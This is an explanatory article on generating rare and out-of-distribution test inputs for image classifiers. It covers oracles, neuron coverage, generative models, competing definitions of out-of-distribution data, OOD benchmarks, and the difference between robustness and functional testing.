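# Generating Rare and Out-of-Distribution Test Inputs to Check Whether Neural Networks Generalise

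## Background: why test inputs are generated for neural networks

Test generation for neural networks is the automatic production of new inputs, usually images, to find cases that a trained network gets wrong. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers have long used programs to generate inputs for other programs. Researchers began adapting it to neural networks around 2017. They usually check a network by scoring it on examples held back from training, but this can miss mistakes on kinds of input that are rare in those examples.

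### Training and held-out data

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In a classifier, the last layer has one output for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest output. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, has ten outputs.

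Developers train such a network to distinguish a 0 from a 6 using correctly labelled images rather than hand-written rules. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the labels, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. To check whether the trained network works on new images, developers split the collection before training, often at random. They train on one part and use the other, the held-out data, only for scoring. The score is usually accuracy, the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly.

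Because the training and held-out examples come from the same collection, held-out accuracy is a good estimate of how often the network will be right on further inputs from the same source. This source is called the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to come. But accuracy is an average, so errors on a rare kind of input have little effect on it.

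*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses handwritten zeros to explain how features combine. Zeros vary in slant and stroke thickness. Some writers slant their zeros heavily and some draw them with thick strokes, but few do both. Suppose that a test set of 10,000 digits contains five heavily slanted, thick-stroked zeros and that the classifier misreads all five. Its accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points. If the test set contains no such zeros, the test doesn't reveal the fault. Collecting more data at random is slow, since at this rate it takes about 200,000 labelled images to obtain a hundred such zeros.

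Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) measure both features in *Morpho-MNIST*. They define thickness as twice the average distance from the stroke's centre line to its edge, and slant as the angle at which the digit leans, calculated from how its ink is spread across the image. They also show how far held-out accuracy can mislead. They trained four kinds of classifier on ordinary digits, then tested them on digits with swollen or broken strokes, which people still read easily. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, scored 98.95% on ordinary held-out digits and about 5.4 points less on the altered ones. A much simpler method, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, scored only 96.25% on ordinary digits but lost just 1.5 points, so it did slightly better than the convolutional network on the altered digits.

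The same problem arises outside handwriting recognition. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. If it mistakes faces with red noses for cars, ordinary testing will probably never reveal the error, because few pictures show such faces. The paper also cites a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a trailer after failing to recognise the trailer's white side against a bright sky, a case that was missing from the company's test set.

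### How a network differs from ordinary software

An ordinary program can reject an input. For example, a function that computes square roots should raise an error when it receives a negative number (Riccio and Tonella, 2022, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*). In the typical structure described in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), the program first checks its input, then processes it if the check succeeds and returns an error otherwise.

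A neural network normally has no such check. It applies the same calculations to any array of numbers of the right size, and one of its classes always gets the highest score. Riccio and Tonella note that an animal classifier shown a car still names an animal. The digit classifier will also return a digit for a photograph of a shoe if someone first shrinks the photograph to the right format. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) draw the same contrast, noting that networks do not crash on invalid inputs whose format is correct.

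This deprives testers of the most convenient sign of trouble, the crash or error message. A wrong digit looks just like a right one. It also means that not every odd answer is a fault. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa write the requirement on a network as

Pr(N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε

Here N(i) is the network's answer to input i, S(i) is the correct answer, V is the set of valid inputs (those the network is supposed to handle) and ε is the error rate its developers will tolerate. The formula covers only inputs in V, so the digit classifier is penalised for misreading a slanted, thick zero but not for labelling a shoe as a 3. Researchers disagree about where V ends, which causes much of the difficulty of test generation.

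### Seeds, test generators and oracles

A test generator is a program that produces new inputs to test a network. Most generators start from a seed, which is an existing or sampled input, such as an image of an ordinary upright zero from the held-out data. The generator alters the seed, with changes that range from brightening a few pixels to rotating the whole image. It then runs the network on the altered input and checks the answer. It may keep a promising input as a new seed, and it repeats the process until it reaches a target or uses up the computation it is allowed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, describes this loop as the typical workflow.

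Checking a network's answer requires an oracle, which is a source of the expected answer for a test input. For held-out images, the oracle is the label that came with the data. A newly generated image has no label, and paying people to label thousands of them would remove much of the benefit of automation. Generators therefore rely on substitutes for human labels, each of which has a weakness.

- **The seed's label.** If the seed was a zero and the alteration was small, the generator assumes that the new image is still a zero. This is the assumption that Riccio and Tonella set out to check. An alteration that closes part of the loop and adds a tail can turn a 0 into a 6, and a network that then answers "6" is right although the test records a failure.
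- **The network's own earlier answer.** In metamorphic testing, the tester alters an input in a way that should not matter and looks for a change in the output. This needs no label, but a network that misreads both the seed and the altered image in the same way passes. Duan and colleagues, who use this oracle, treat a changed answer as a sign of instability and not as proof of an error.
- **Other networks.** In differential testing, several networks with the same task receive the same input. If they disagree about which digit an image shows, at least one of them is wrong. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore on this principle. Its blind spot is a shared mistake: if slanted, thick zeros were scarce in the training data of every network, all of them may misread such a zero in the same way.

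### Neuron coverage

Testers also want to know how thorough their tests are. For ordinary software, a common measure is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks because almost every input runs the same code. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

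They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the number of activated neurons divided by the total. If a test set activates 36 of a network's 52 neurons, its coverage is 69%. Later measures are finer. One divides the range of outputs each neuron showed during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, is based on how far a test input's activations lie from those of the training data.

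Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that any coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests, not depend on the order of the tests, and have a known maximum. Neuron coverage has these properties, but NLC, a newer measure based on variance, lacks them. For example, two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests at least as much.

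Most of the evidence suggests that high coverage does not reliably help to find faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test subsets with the number of faults each one revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Most of the later comparisons that Guo and colleagues review found similar results for neuron coverage, though surprise coverage did better in several of them. Invalid inputs can also inflate coverage. In the 52-neuron digit classifier that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa examined, valid images from one generator activated 36 neurons, and adding invalid images from the same generator raised the count to 42. Many generators still target neuron coverage, but a high value is weak evidence that a network can classify unusual inputs correctly.

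### The image datasets

Studies in this area often use four public collections of labelled images. The last column shows how many of the 89 studies in Guo and colleagues' survey used each one.

| Dataset | Contents | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels, ten classes | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes | 48 |
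| ImageNet | More than a million larger photographs of objects and animals, 1,000 classes in the usual version | 25 |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house-number digits taken from street images, 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes | 16 |

The heavy use of MNIST limits what the results can support, because the features of a handwritten digit are much easier to list and measure than those of a photograph of a dog in a garden.

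### Generative models

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and nearly all possible combinations of values look like noise. Changing pixels one at a time is therefore unlikely to turn an upright zero into a slanted zero, because many pixels must change together. Many recent test generators instead use a generative model, a network trained to produce new data resembling its training data.

These generative models produce each image from a vector in a latent space, and the vector is usually much shorter than the list of pixels. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), for example, one model generates MNIST digits from vectors of 100 numbers, and another generates ImageNet pictures from vectors of 128. Changing a vector slightly may alter the slant or thickness of a digit and still leave it plausible.

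A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate, and the decoder turns a vector sampled from that distribution back into an image. Training brings the reconstruction closer to the original image and pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). A tester can produce a new image by sampling a vector from the standard normal distribution and decoding it, or by encoding a seed image, shifting its vector a little and decoding the result. One variant, the VQ-VAE, replaces latent vectors with the nearest entries in a learned list before decoding, which helps to keep the output plausible.

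A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained against each other, so the generator's images become harder to distinguish from real ones. A basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the latent vector for an existing photograph takes an extra step. Testers therefore usually start from a sampled vector.

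During training, a diffusion model learns to predict random noise that was added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion, which *Benchmarking Generative AI Models* adapted to each dataset, does this in the latent space of an autoencoder, guided by a written prompt.

All of these models depend on their training data, which are often the same data used to train the classifier. Castro and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without the bell-curve requirement) only on digits with strokes thinner than three pixels. When they gave it thicker digits, the reconstructions were consistently thinner than the originals. A tester who wants thick, slanted zeros may have the same problem, because a model trained on few of them may be poor at producing them.

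## What it means for an input to be rare or outside the training distribution

A heavily slanted zero with thick strokes is unusual, but it comes from the same source as the other MNIST digits. A typed zero, a letter K and a screen full of static differ from the training digits in other ways, yet researchers may call all three out of distribution (OOD). Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this loose usage may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

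### Four ways of being unusual

A rare input comes from a low-probability region of the training distribution, so collecting more data from the same source would eventually produce similar inputs. Statisticians call such inputs outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier does not necessarily mean the source has changed.

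In covariate shift, a familiar class appears in unfamiliar conditions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define it by two conditions:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) and P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

Here x is the image and y is its label. The images change, but the rule that connects an image to its label does not, as when a network trained on handwritten digits is tested on typed ones. The correct answer is still one of the network's ten classes, so a network that generalises well should find it.

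In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, such as a letter K shown to a digit classifier. None of the classifier's ten outputs is correct, so the best a system can do is reject the input or flag it for review.

Some inputs, such as static or a blank frame, belong to no class. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein made synthetic images that resemble no real photograph, partly because a failing camera could produce something similar. They used the images to test OOD detectors, programs that flag inputs as out of distribution. Surprisingly many detectors missed these supposedly easy cases, including some that did well on natural photographs.

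To test whether a network generalises, a tester needs inputs that have a right answer, which rules out letters and static for a digit classifier. Common definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not separate those that have a right answer from those that don't. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2026 tutorial, describes OOD detection as rejecting inputs whose labels do not overlap with the training set or whose feature values lie outside it. A system built to that definition might reject a typed 7 that its users want it to read.

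### Four hard examples

The same picture can fall under different headings, depending on where the training data came from and which classes the network must tell apart.

A picture of a zebra standing in snow can be rare or outside the training distribution, depending on where the training photographs came from. If they came from the web, a few probably show zebras at zoos in winter, so the picture is rare. If they all came from cameras on a savannah reserve, the picture is a case of covariate shift, because taking more photographs there would almost never produce one like it. In both cases, "zebra" is the right answer if the task is to name the animal. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) gives the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a network that classifies scenes, but a network that recognises objects should still recognise the object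 in front of it.

Whether a new breed of dog counts as a new class depends on the classes that the classifier uses. It is a new class for a classifier of breeds, but a familiar class with an unfamiliar appearance for a classifier with the classes "dog" and "vehicle". Yang and colleagues treat a cat shown to the dog-and-vehicle classifier as ambiguous. The cat is a new class by its label, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and by that rule the cat is only a new kind of animal.

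Whether a white digit on a red background is outside the training distribution depends on the dataset. MNIST images are greyscale, with white digits on black, so an MNIST classifier can process the coloured picture only after it is converted to greyscale. The usual conversion turns pure red into a dark grey of about 30% brightness, so the classifier receives a white digit on grey instead of black, which is covariate shift. Among the house numbers in SVHN, a white digit on a red plate may be ordinary.

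Pure static has no correct label for any of these classifiers. But adding a little static to a readable 7 is only covariate shift, because the correct label is still 7. As the noise increases, the digit gradually disappears, and no single noise level separates a hard image of a 7 from an image with no digit.

Safety engineers also have to consider whether an input falls within the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that a model failed to learn in training. The sign is within those conditions but outside what the model has learned, so anyone who calls an input "outside" needs to specify what it is outside of, as well as how that is measured.

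### Density, distance and typicality

There are at least three ways to measure how far an input is from the training data. Probability density, written p(x), describes how concentrated the distribution is around a point, and a low value marks the input as unusual. A tester can instead measure the distance from the input to the nearest training example. Typicality compares the density of the input with the densities that samples normally have, so a point can be atypical because its density is too high. In the version for single inputs used by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, x is typical if

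| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution and ε is a small tolerance.

These measures can disagree completely. Take a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, from which each sample is a list of 100 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If r is the distance of a point from the origin, then

log p(x) = −50 log(2π) − r²/2

The density is therefore highest at the origin. But r² is the sum of 100 squared numbers that each average 1, so it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. More than 99% of samples lie between 8 and 12 units from the origin. The chance of drawing one within 5 units is below one in ten trillion, even though the density at the origin is about 5 × 10²¹ times the density at a distance of 10. This is because a thin shell of radius 10 has so much more volume than a small ball around the centre that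 it holds nearly all the probability.

The table compares three points, assuming a training set of 50,000 samples from this distribution. The typicality gap, the left-hand side of the condition above, is ½ |100 − r²| here.

| Point | Log density | Distance to nearest training example | Typicality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | −92 | about 7 | 50 |
| An ordinary new sample, r = 10 | −142 | about 11 | 0 |
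| A near copy of an extreme training example, r = 13 | −176 | almost 0 | about 35 |

The origin is the most normal of the three points when judged by density, and the near copy is the least normal. When judged by distance from the training data, the near copy is the most normal and the ordinary new sample is the least. The new sample is the most normal only when judged by typicality.

Nalisnick and colleagues use images to illustrate that a model may almost never generate the inputs to which it assigns the highest density. They centred a normal distribution on a uniformly grey image, which gave that image the highest density, but the samples never looked like it. They also mention a generative model of clothing pictures that assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had seen the model produce one.

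The same problem affects real datasets. Glow, a generative model that calculates densities, assigned higher density to SVHN house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles it was trained on. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this is to be expected. If the training data follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the new data follow one with the same mean and a tiny variance, the new data cluster near the peak and so have a higher average density under the training distribution. Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing how probable an input is under each of the two distributions, but a tester rarely has a model of the second one. Programs that use density alone to judge whether a generated image is valid have the same problem as Glow. Testing for typicality only partly solves it. Nalisnick and colleagues used typicality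 to detect several of the datasets that density misses, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection. Density depends on how someone chose to record the data. If a reversible function f re-encodes each input, then

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

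The divisor measures how much f stretches space around x, so stretching a region lowers its density without changing the information. Under weak assumptions, some re-encoding makes the density the same everywhere, and then neither density nor typicality can single out any input. Le Lan and Dinh also note that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. For a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, people usually exclude the tails beyond ±1.96, but excluding the narrow strip between −0.063 and 0.063 would also keep 95%. The choice to exclude the tails comes from outside knowledge about which deviations matter.

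Distance also depends on the encoding. Suppose a white digit on black has 600 background pixels. Raising each from 0 to 0.3, as in the conversion from red, moves the image 0.3 × √600 ≈ 7.3 units and leaves the digit as readable as before. Turning a 3 into an 8 might take only 20 pixels changed from black to white, which moves the image a shorter distance, √20 ≈ 4.5. Researchers therefore often measure distance between features, the values that a network calculates in one of its later layers, but the result then depends on what that network learned.

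The vocabulary is not settled either. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "atypicality" to mean low density within the predicted class, estimated from the distance to nearby training examples in feature space. The paper's method ranks unlabelled test inputs so that people can label the most likely failures first. It combines atypicality with ambiguity, which is how evenly the network's prediction is split between two classes, and it performed best in 14 of 18 comparisons and second best in the other four. Using both measures helps because a network can fail on an ordinary-looking digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and also on a strange digit that it classifies confidently.

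### The long tail and memorisation

There may be many kinds of rare input. Pictures of birds, for example, fall into groups by species, viewpoint and setting. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of such subpopulations, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones.

In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If the rest of the data gives no clue to the label of such an example, the learner has to memorise the label or get it wrong. Memorising it helps if the subpopulation's true frequency is around 1/n, because more inputs from that subpopulation will probably turn up later. If the frequency is far lower, memorising gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from a single example which case applies. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n together make up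 a substantial share of all inputs, so the learner does best to memorise all of these single examples, including useless ones and some with wrong labels.

Feldman measures memorisation by training with and without the example in question:

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without example i]

Here S is the training set and h the resulting classifier. A value near 1 means that the network classifies the example correctly only because it was trained on it. Feldman also calculates how much not memorising increases error for 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these samples has an error rate about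 7 percentage points higher.

Feldman cites private training methods as supporting evidence, because they limit how much a network can depend on any one example. One such method reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, against 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained normally. The gap is consistent with the theory, but private training also restricts learning in other ways, so lost memorisation may not be the whole cause. It is also unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets, according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea to combinations of features, which suggests that a network that has memorised a few slanted zeros and a few thick ones might be better at recognising a zero that is both.

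A correct answer on a rare training image is weak evidence that the network can handle other images of that kind, so the test needs new ones. A whole subpopulation may also be missing from the training set. If its frequency is 1 in 50,000, a random training set of 50,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Inputs from a missing subpopulation are inside the training distribution but may be unlike anything in the training set, and some generators look for them by sampling the rare regions of a latent space.

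### The convex hull and "extrapolation"

People often say that neural networks interpolate well between training examples but fail when they extrapolate. One precise version of this claim uses the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under this definition, a network interpolates on new inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on those outside it.

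Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, on this definition, almost every new input with more than about 100 dimensions requires extrapolation. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it would be about 10¹¹⁵, and MNIST has 60,000 training images.

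Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which do not fill a ball evenly. They took a random selection of features from a network trained on ImageNet and counted how many CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 features, 92% did. With 20 features 21% did, and with 30 none did. Data that vary in only a few underlying ways can have the same problem. In a simulation, points along a single curved line fell outside the hull just as often, because the result depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

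Every ordinary held-out image lies outside the hull, and networks still classify about 99% of new MNIST digits correctly, so being outside the hull is hardly a sign of trouble. The hull also contains inputs that are rare or outside the distribution, such as the pixel-by-pixel average of a 0 and a 1, which is not a digit, and the origin in the 100-dimensional example, which practically never occurs. Saying that a network "fails to extrapolate" is therefore uninformative if extrapolation means handling inputs outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when the distribution has not shifted.

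How far an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, but that the extent of this extrapolation is limited. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which deals with where to trust a learned model during optimisation, says the hull may be too conservative and discusses enlarging it.

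### What OOD benchmarks measure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark mixes held-out images from the dataset a network was trained on with images from another dataset, then measures how well a detector separates the two. The usual metric, AUROC, is the probability that the detector assigns a higher anomaly score to a random OOD image than to a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

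Ahmed and Courville object that many of these pairings have little practical relevance. Simple image statistics can separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Tiny ImageNet, another common partner for CIFAR-10, shares classes with it, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds, so a detector may succeed by picking up quirks in how each dataset was assembled. A useful network should ignore differences in cameras or image compression. Ahmed and Courville recommend leaving out one class at a time from a single dataset and checking whether the detector flags it. They suggest harder tests using groups of closely related ImageNet classes, such as 12 kinds of hound or 6 kinds of spider.

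Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many supposedly OOD images are not OOD. They inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets used with ImageNet and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes. Such objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 25.6% from Textures, whose "striped" category often shows zebras. The rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of plant photographs (2.5%).

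This contamination penalises good networks. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the share of OOD images that detectors missed fell by more than half in some cases. They then built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 images they had checked individually.

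A clean benchmark of new classes can differ from the training data in style or source. Yang and colleagues reduced this difference by taking 31,807 images of new classes from the larger collection to which the standard ImageNet dataset belongs. The simplest detection method flags an image if the network's highest class probability is low. Newer detectors had outperformed it by up to 5.5 percentage points of AUROC on an older benchmark, but their largest advantage on the new images was under one point. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier remained 98% confident in the right answer, but one detector's score for the photograph went from being higher than those of over 99% of the OOD images to being higher than those of only 61%. Some detectors also separated blurred images from normal ones when attached to an untrained network, which has no training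 distribution.

Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that popular detectors measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution (OOD). Some measure whether the network's features for an input are unlike those from training. But a network learns only the features it needs to separate its classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, a feature-based detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. Other detectors measure whether the network is uncertain which class to choose. But a network can be uncertain about an in-distribution photograph that contains several objects, and confident about an unfamiliar object. With thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, these detectors also accepted on average more than 60% of the OOD images. Using larger networks reduced these errors only slowly.

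One proposal defines an input as in distribution if the network classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not. This definition may suit a warning system, but it is useless for testing generalisation because no network could then fail on an in-distribution input.

### Drawing a line through a gradual change

Even with a perfect detector, someone would have to decide how different an input must be from the training data to count as out-of-distribution. Some benchmarks, for example, count "African bush elephant" as a new class for a network trained on "African elephant". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains you can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They propose measuring the amount of change instead of setting a cutoff.

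Long and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and divide its features into one half for content and one for style. They measure each test image's distance to the nearest ImageNet training image in each half, then sort the images into eight levels of content change and eight of style change. From the lowest to the highest level of content change, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 percentage points. Style made much less difference, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. The likely reason is that these photographs varied little in style. When Long and colleagues added generated pictures in styles as extreme as paper cut-outs, the strangest styles were easier for many detectors to flag, even though style alone does not change what a picture shows.

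The scale has its own weakness, since its units depend on how CLIP measures similarity. But researchers have not agreed on a sharp boundary either. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still describes the definition of OOD as "spanning a continuum of interpretations", and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to identify the kind of shift instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For slanted zeros, a tester can plot accuracy against the angle of slant to see where the network begins to fail, without deciding at which angle a zero leaves the distribution.

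## Functional tests and robustness tests

To test a network on slanted zeros, a tester can run a robustness test, which slants a labelled upright zero a few degrees at a time and checks whether the network still outputs "0". The original's label gives the expected answer for each slanted copy. The tester can also run a functional test, which uses new zeros that a person or a generative model drew at a slant and needs expected answers from another source.

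### Formal definitions

A robustness test starts from a labelled seed (x, y) that the network f classifies correctly. The tester looks for an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest change the tester allows. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any pixel as the distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.3, every pixel may become up to 0.3 lighter or darker. Researchers call an x′ that meets both conditions an adversarial example.

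A functional test looks for an input x′ such that

x′ ∈ V and f(x′) ≠ S(x′)

As before, V is the set of valid inputs and S(x′) is the correct answer. The generator may start from a seed, but the definition doesn't limit how far x′ may be from it. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts a test as failed when the network's prediction differs from S(x′). The paper argues for generating new images because small changes to existing ones do not show how a network handles features that vary naturally in the training data.

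The two definitions also compare f(x′) with different things, the seed's label y in one case and the correct answer for the new input in the other. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three such comparisons in the literature on adversarial examples:

- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ S(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ S(x′)

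The robustness test above uses the corrupted-instance comparison, and the functional test uses the error-region comparison. The table applies all three to a seed that shows a 3.

| Altered image shows | Network's answers (seed, altered image) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 | 3, 8 | failure | failure | failure |
| a 5 | 3, 5 | failure | failure | pass |
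| a 5 | 3, 3 | pass | pass | failure |
| a 3 | 8, 8 | pass | failure | failure |
| a 3 | 8, 3 | failure | pass | pass |

All three definitions agree if the network classifies the seed correctly and the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption "truth proximity". They recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one under which every failure is a wrong answer, but it is the hardest to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that testers usually have no labels for altered inputs, and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead.

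### Correctness, generalisation and robustness

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, distinguish three requirements that a network's predictions may have to meet. Correctness means performing well on new inputs from the training distribution, which held-out accuracy measures. Generalisation means performing well on a slightly different distribution. Robustness concerns how much the network's behaviour changes under small perturbations, which may be crafted by an attacker or imitate natural ones.

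A functional test can check correctness or generalisation, depending on the input. A thick, slanted zero is rare but comes from the training distribution, so under this scheme a network that misreads it has a correctness problem. Misreading a typed 7, which comes from outside that distribution, is a generalisation problem. Many writers on test generation use "generalisation" for both kinds of problem.

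Software engineers also use "robustness" in an older sense, which the standards body IEEE defines as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". In that sense, showing a shoe to a digit classifier is a robustness test, which the classifier would pass by rejecting the picture. The definition with ε excludes this test, because every test input must lie close to a labelled digit.

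Ghamizi and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers on testing neural networks, published in leading software engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. Nine used their methods to improve correctness or robustness. Twenty-six proposed ways to generate inputs, but none of the 30 measured whether the generated inputs improved generalisation.

### How far a seed's label can be trusted

A robustness test assumes that x′ has the same label as its seed x, and this assumption becomes less safe as x′ moves away from x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that it can fail even at values of ε that researchers commonly use for MNIST. They took 100 random test digits for each value of ε. For each digit, a program found the closest image from another class, after small rotations and shifts to align the two,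 and used it to alter the digit by no more than ε. Several people then labelled the results, and the label counted as changed if more than 70% of them agreed on a different digit.

| Largest change to a pixel | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These alterations were meant to change the digit, so random noise of the same size would change it far less often. But a test generator does not alter images at random either. If it searches for changes that make the network classify a 3 as a 5, some of the changes it finds may make the image look more like a 5.

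The study also tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the labelled answer for 87% of the MNIST test digits, however anyone altered the pixels by up to 0.4. On digits altered within that limit, its answers matched people's only 60% of the time when the program had made the changes and 12% when a person had. It kept answering "3" for pictures that people now read as a 5, which counts as a pass in a robustness test.

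A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Someone with one labelled example of each class could then classify any new image correctly by choosing the nearest example.

### Other sources of the expected answer

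Metamorphic tests rely on a rule about how the correct answer should respond to a change in the input. *TestifAI* (2026) uses the rule that rotating an image leaves the answer unchanged, and measures robustness as the share of labelled test images that the network still classifies correctly after rotation. Using the labels also catches cases where the network gives the same wrong answer for the original and rotated images. But the result is still wrong if rotating a particular image changes its correct answer.

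Disagreement between networks proves an error only if the image has a single correct answer, and a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have none. Disagreement also doesn't show which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues labelled generated images by a majority vote of the networks so that they could retrain the networks on them. If two of three networks misread a digit in the same way, the vote gives it the wrong label.

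Some generative models accept a class as input, so a tester can request a 5 and use "5" as the expected answer. Mimicry, a test generator built on such a model, obtains its seeds this way. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the classifier's answer does not match the requested class, Mimicry discards the image and generates another, since the image already causes a failure. But the generative model might have drawn a 6, in which case the classifier was right. The test can also miss a real error if the training data contain mislabelled digits, because a generative model and a classifier trained on them may make the same mistake.

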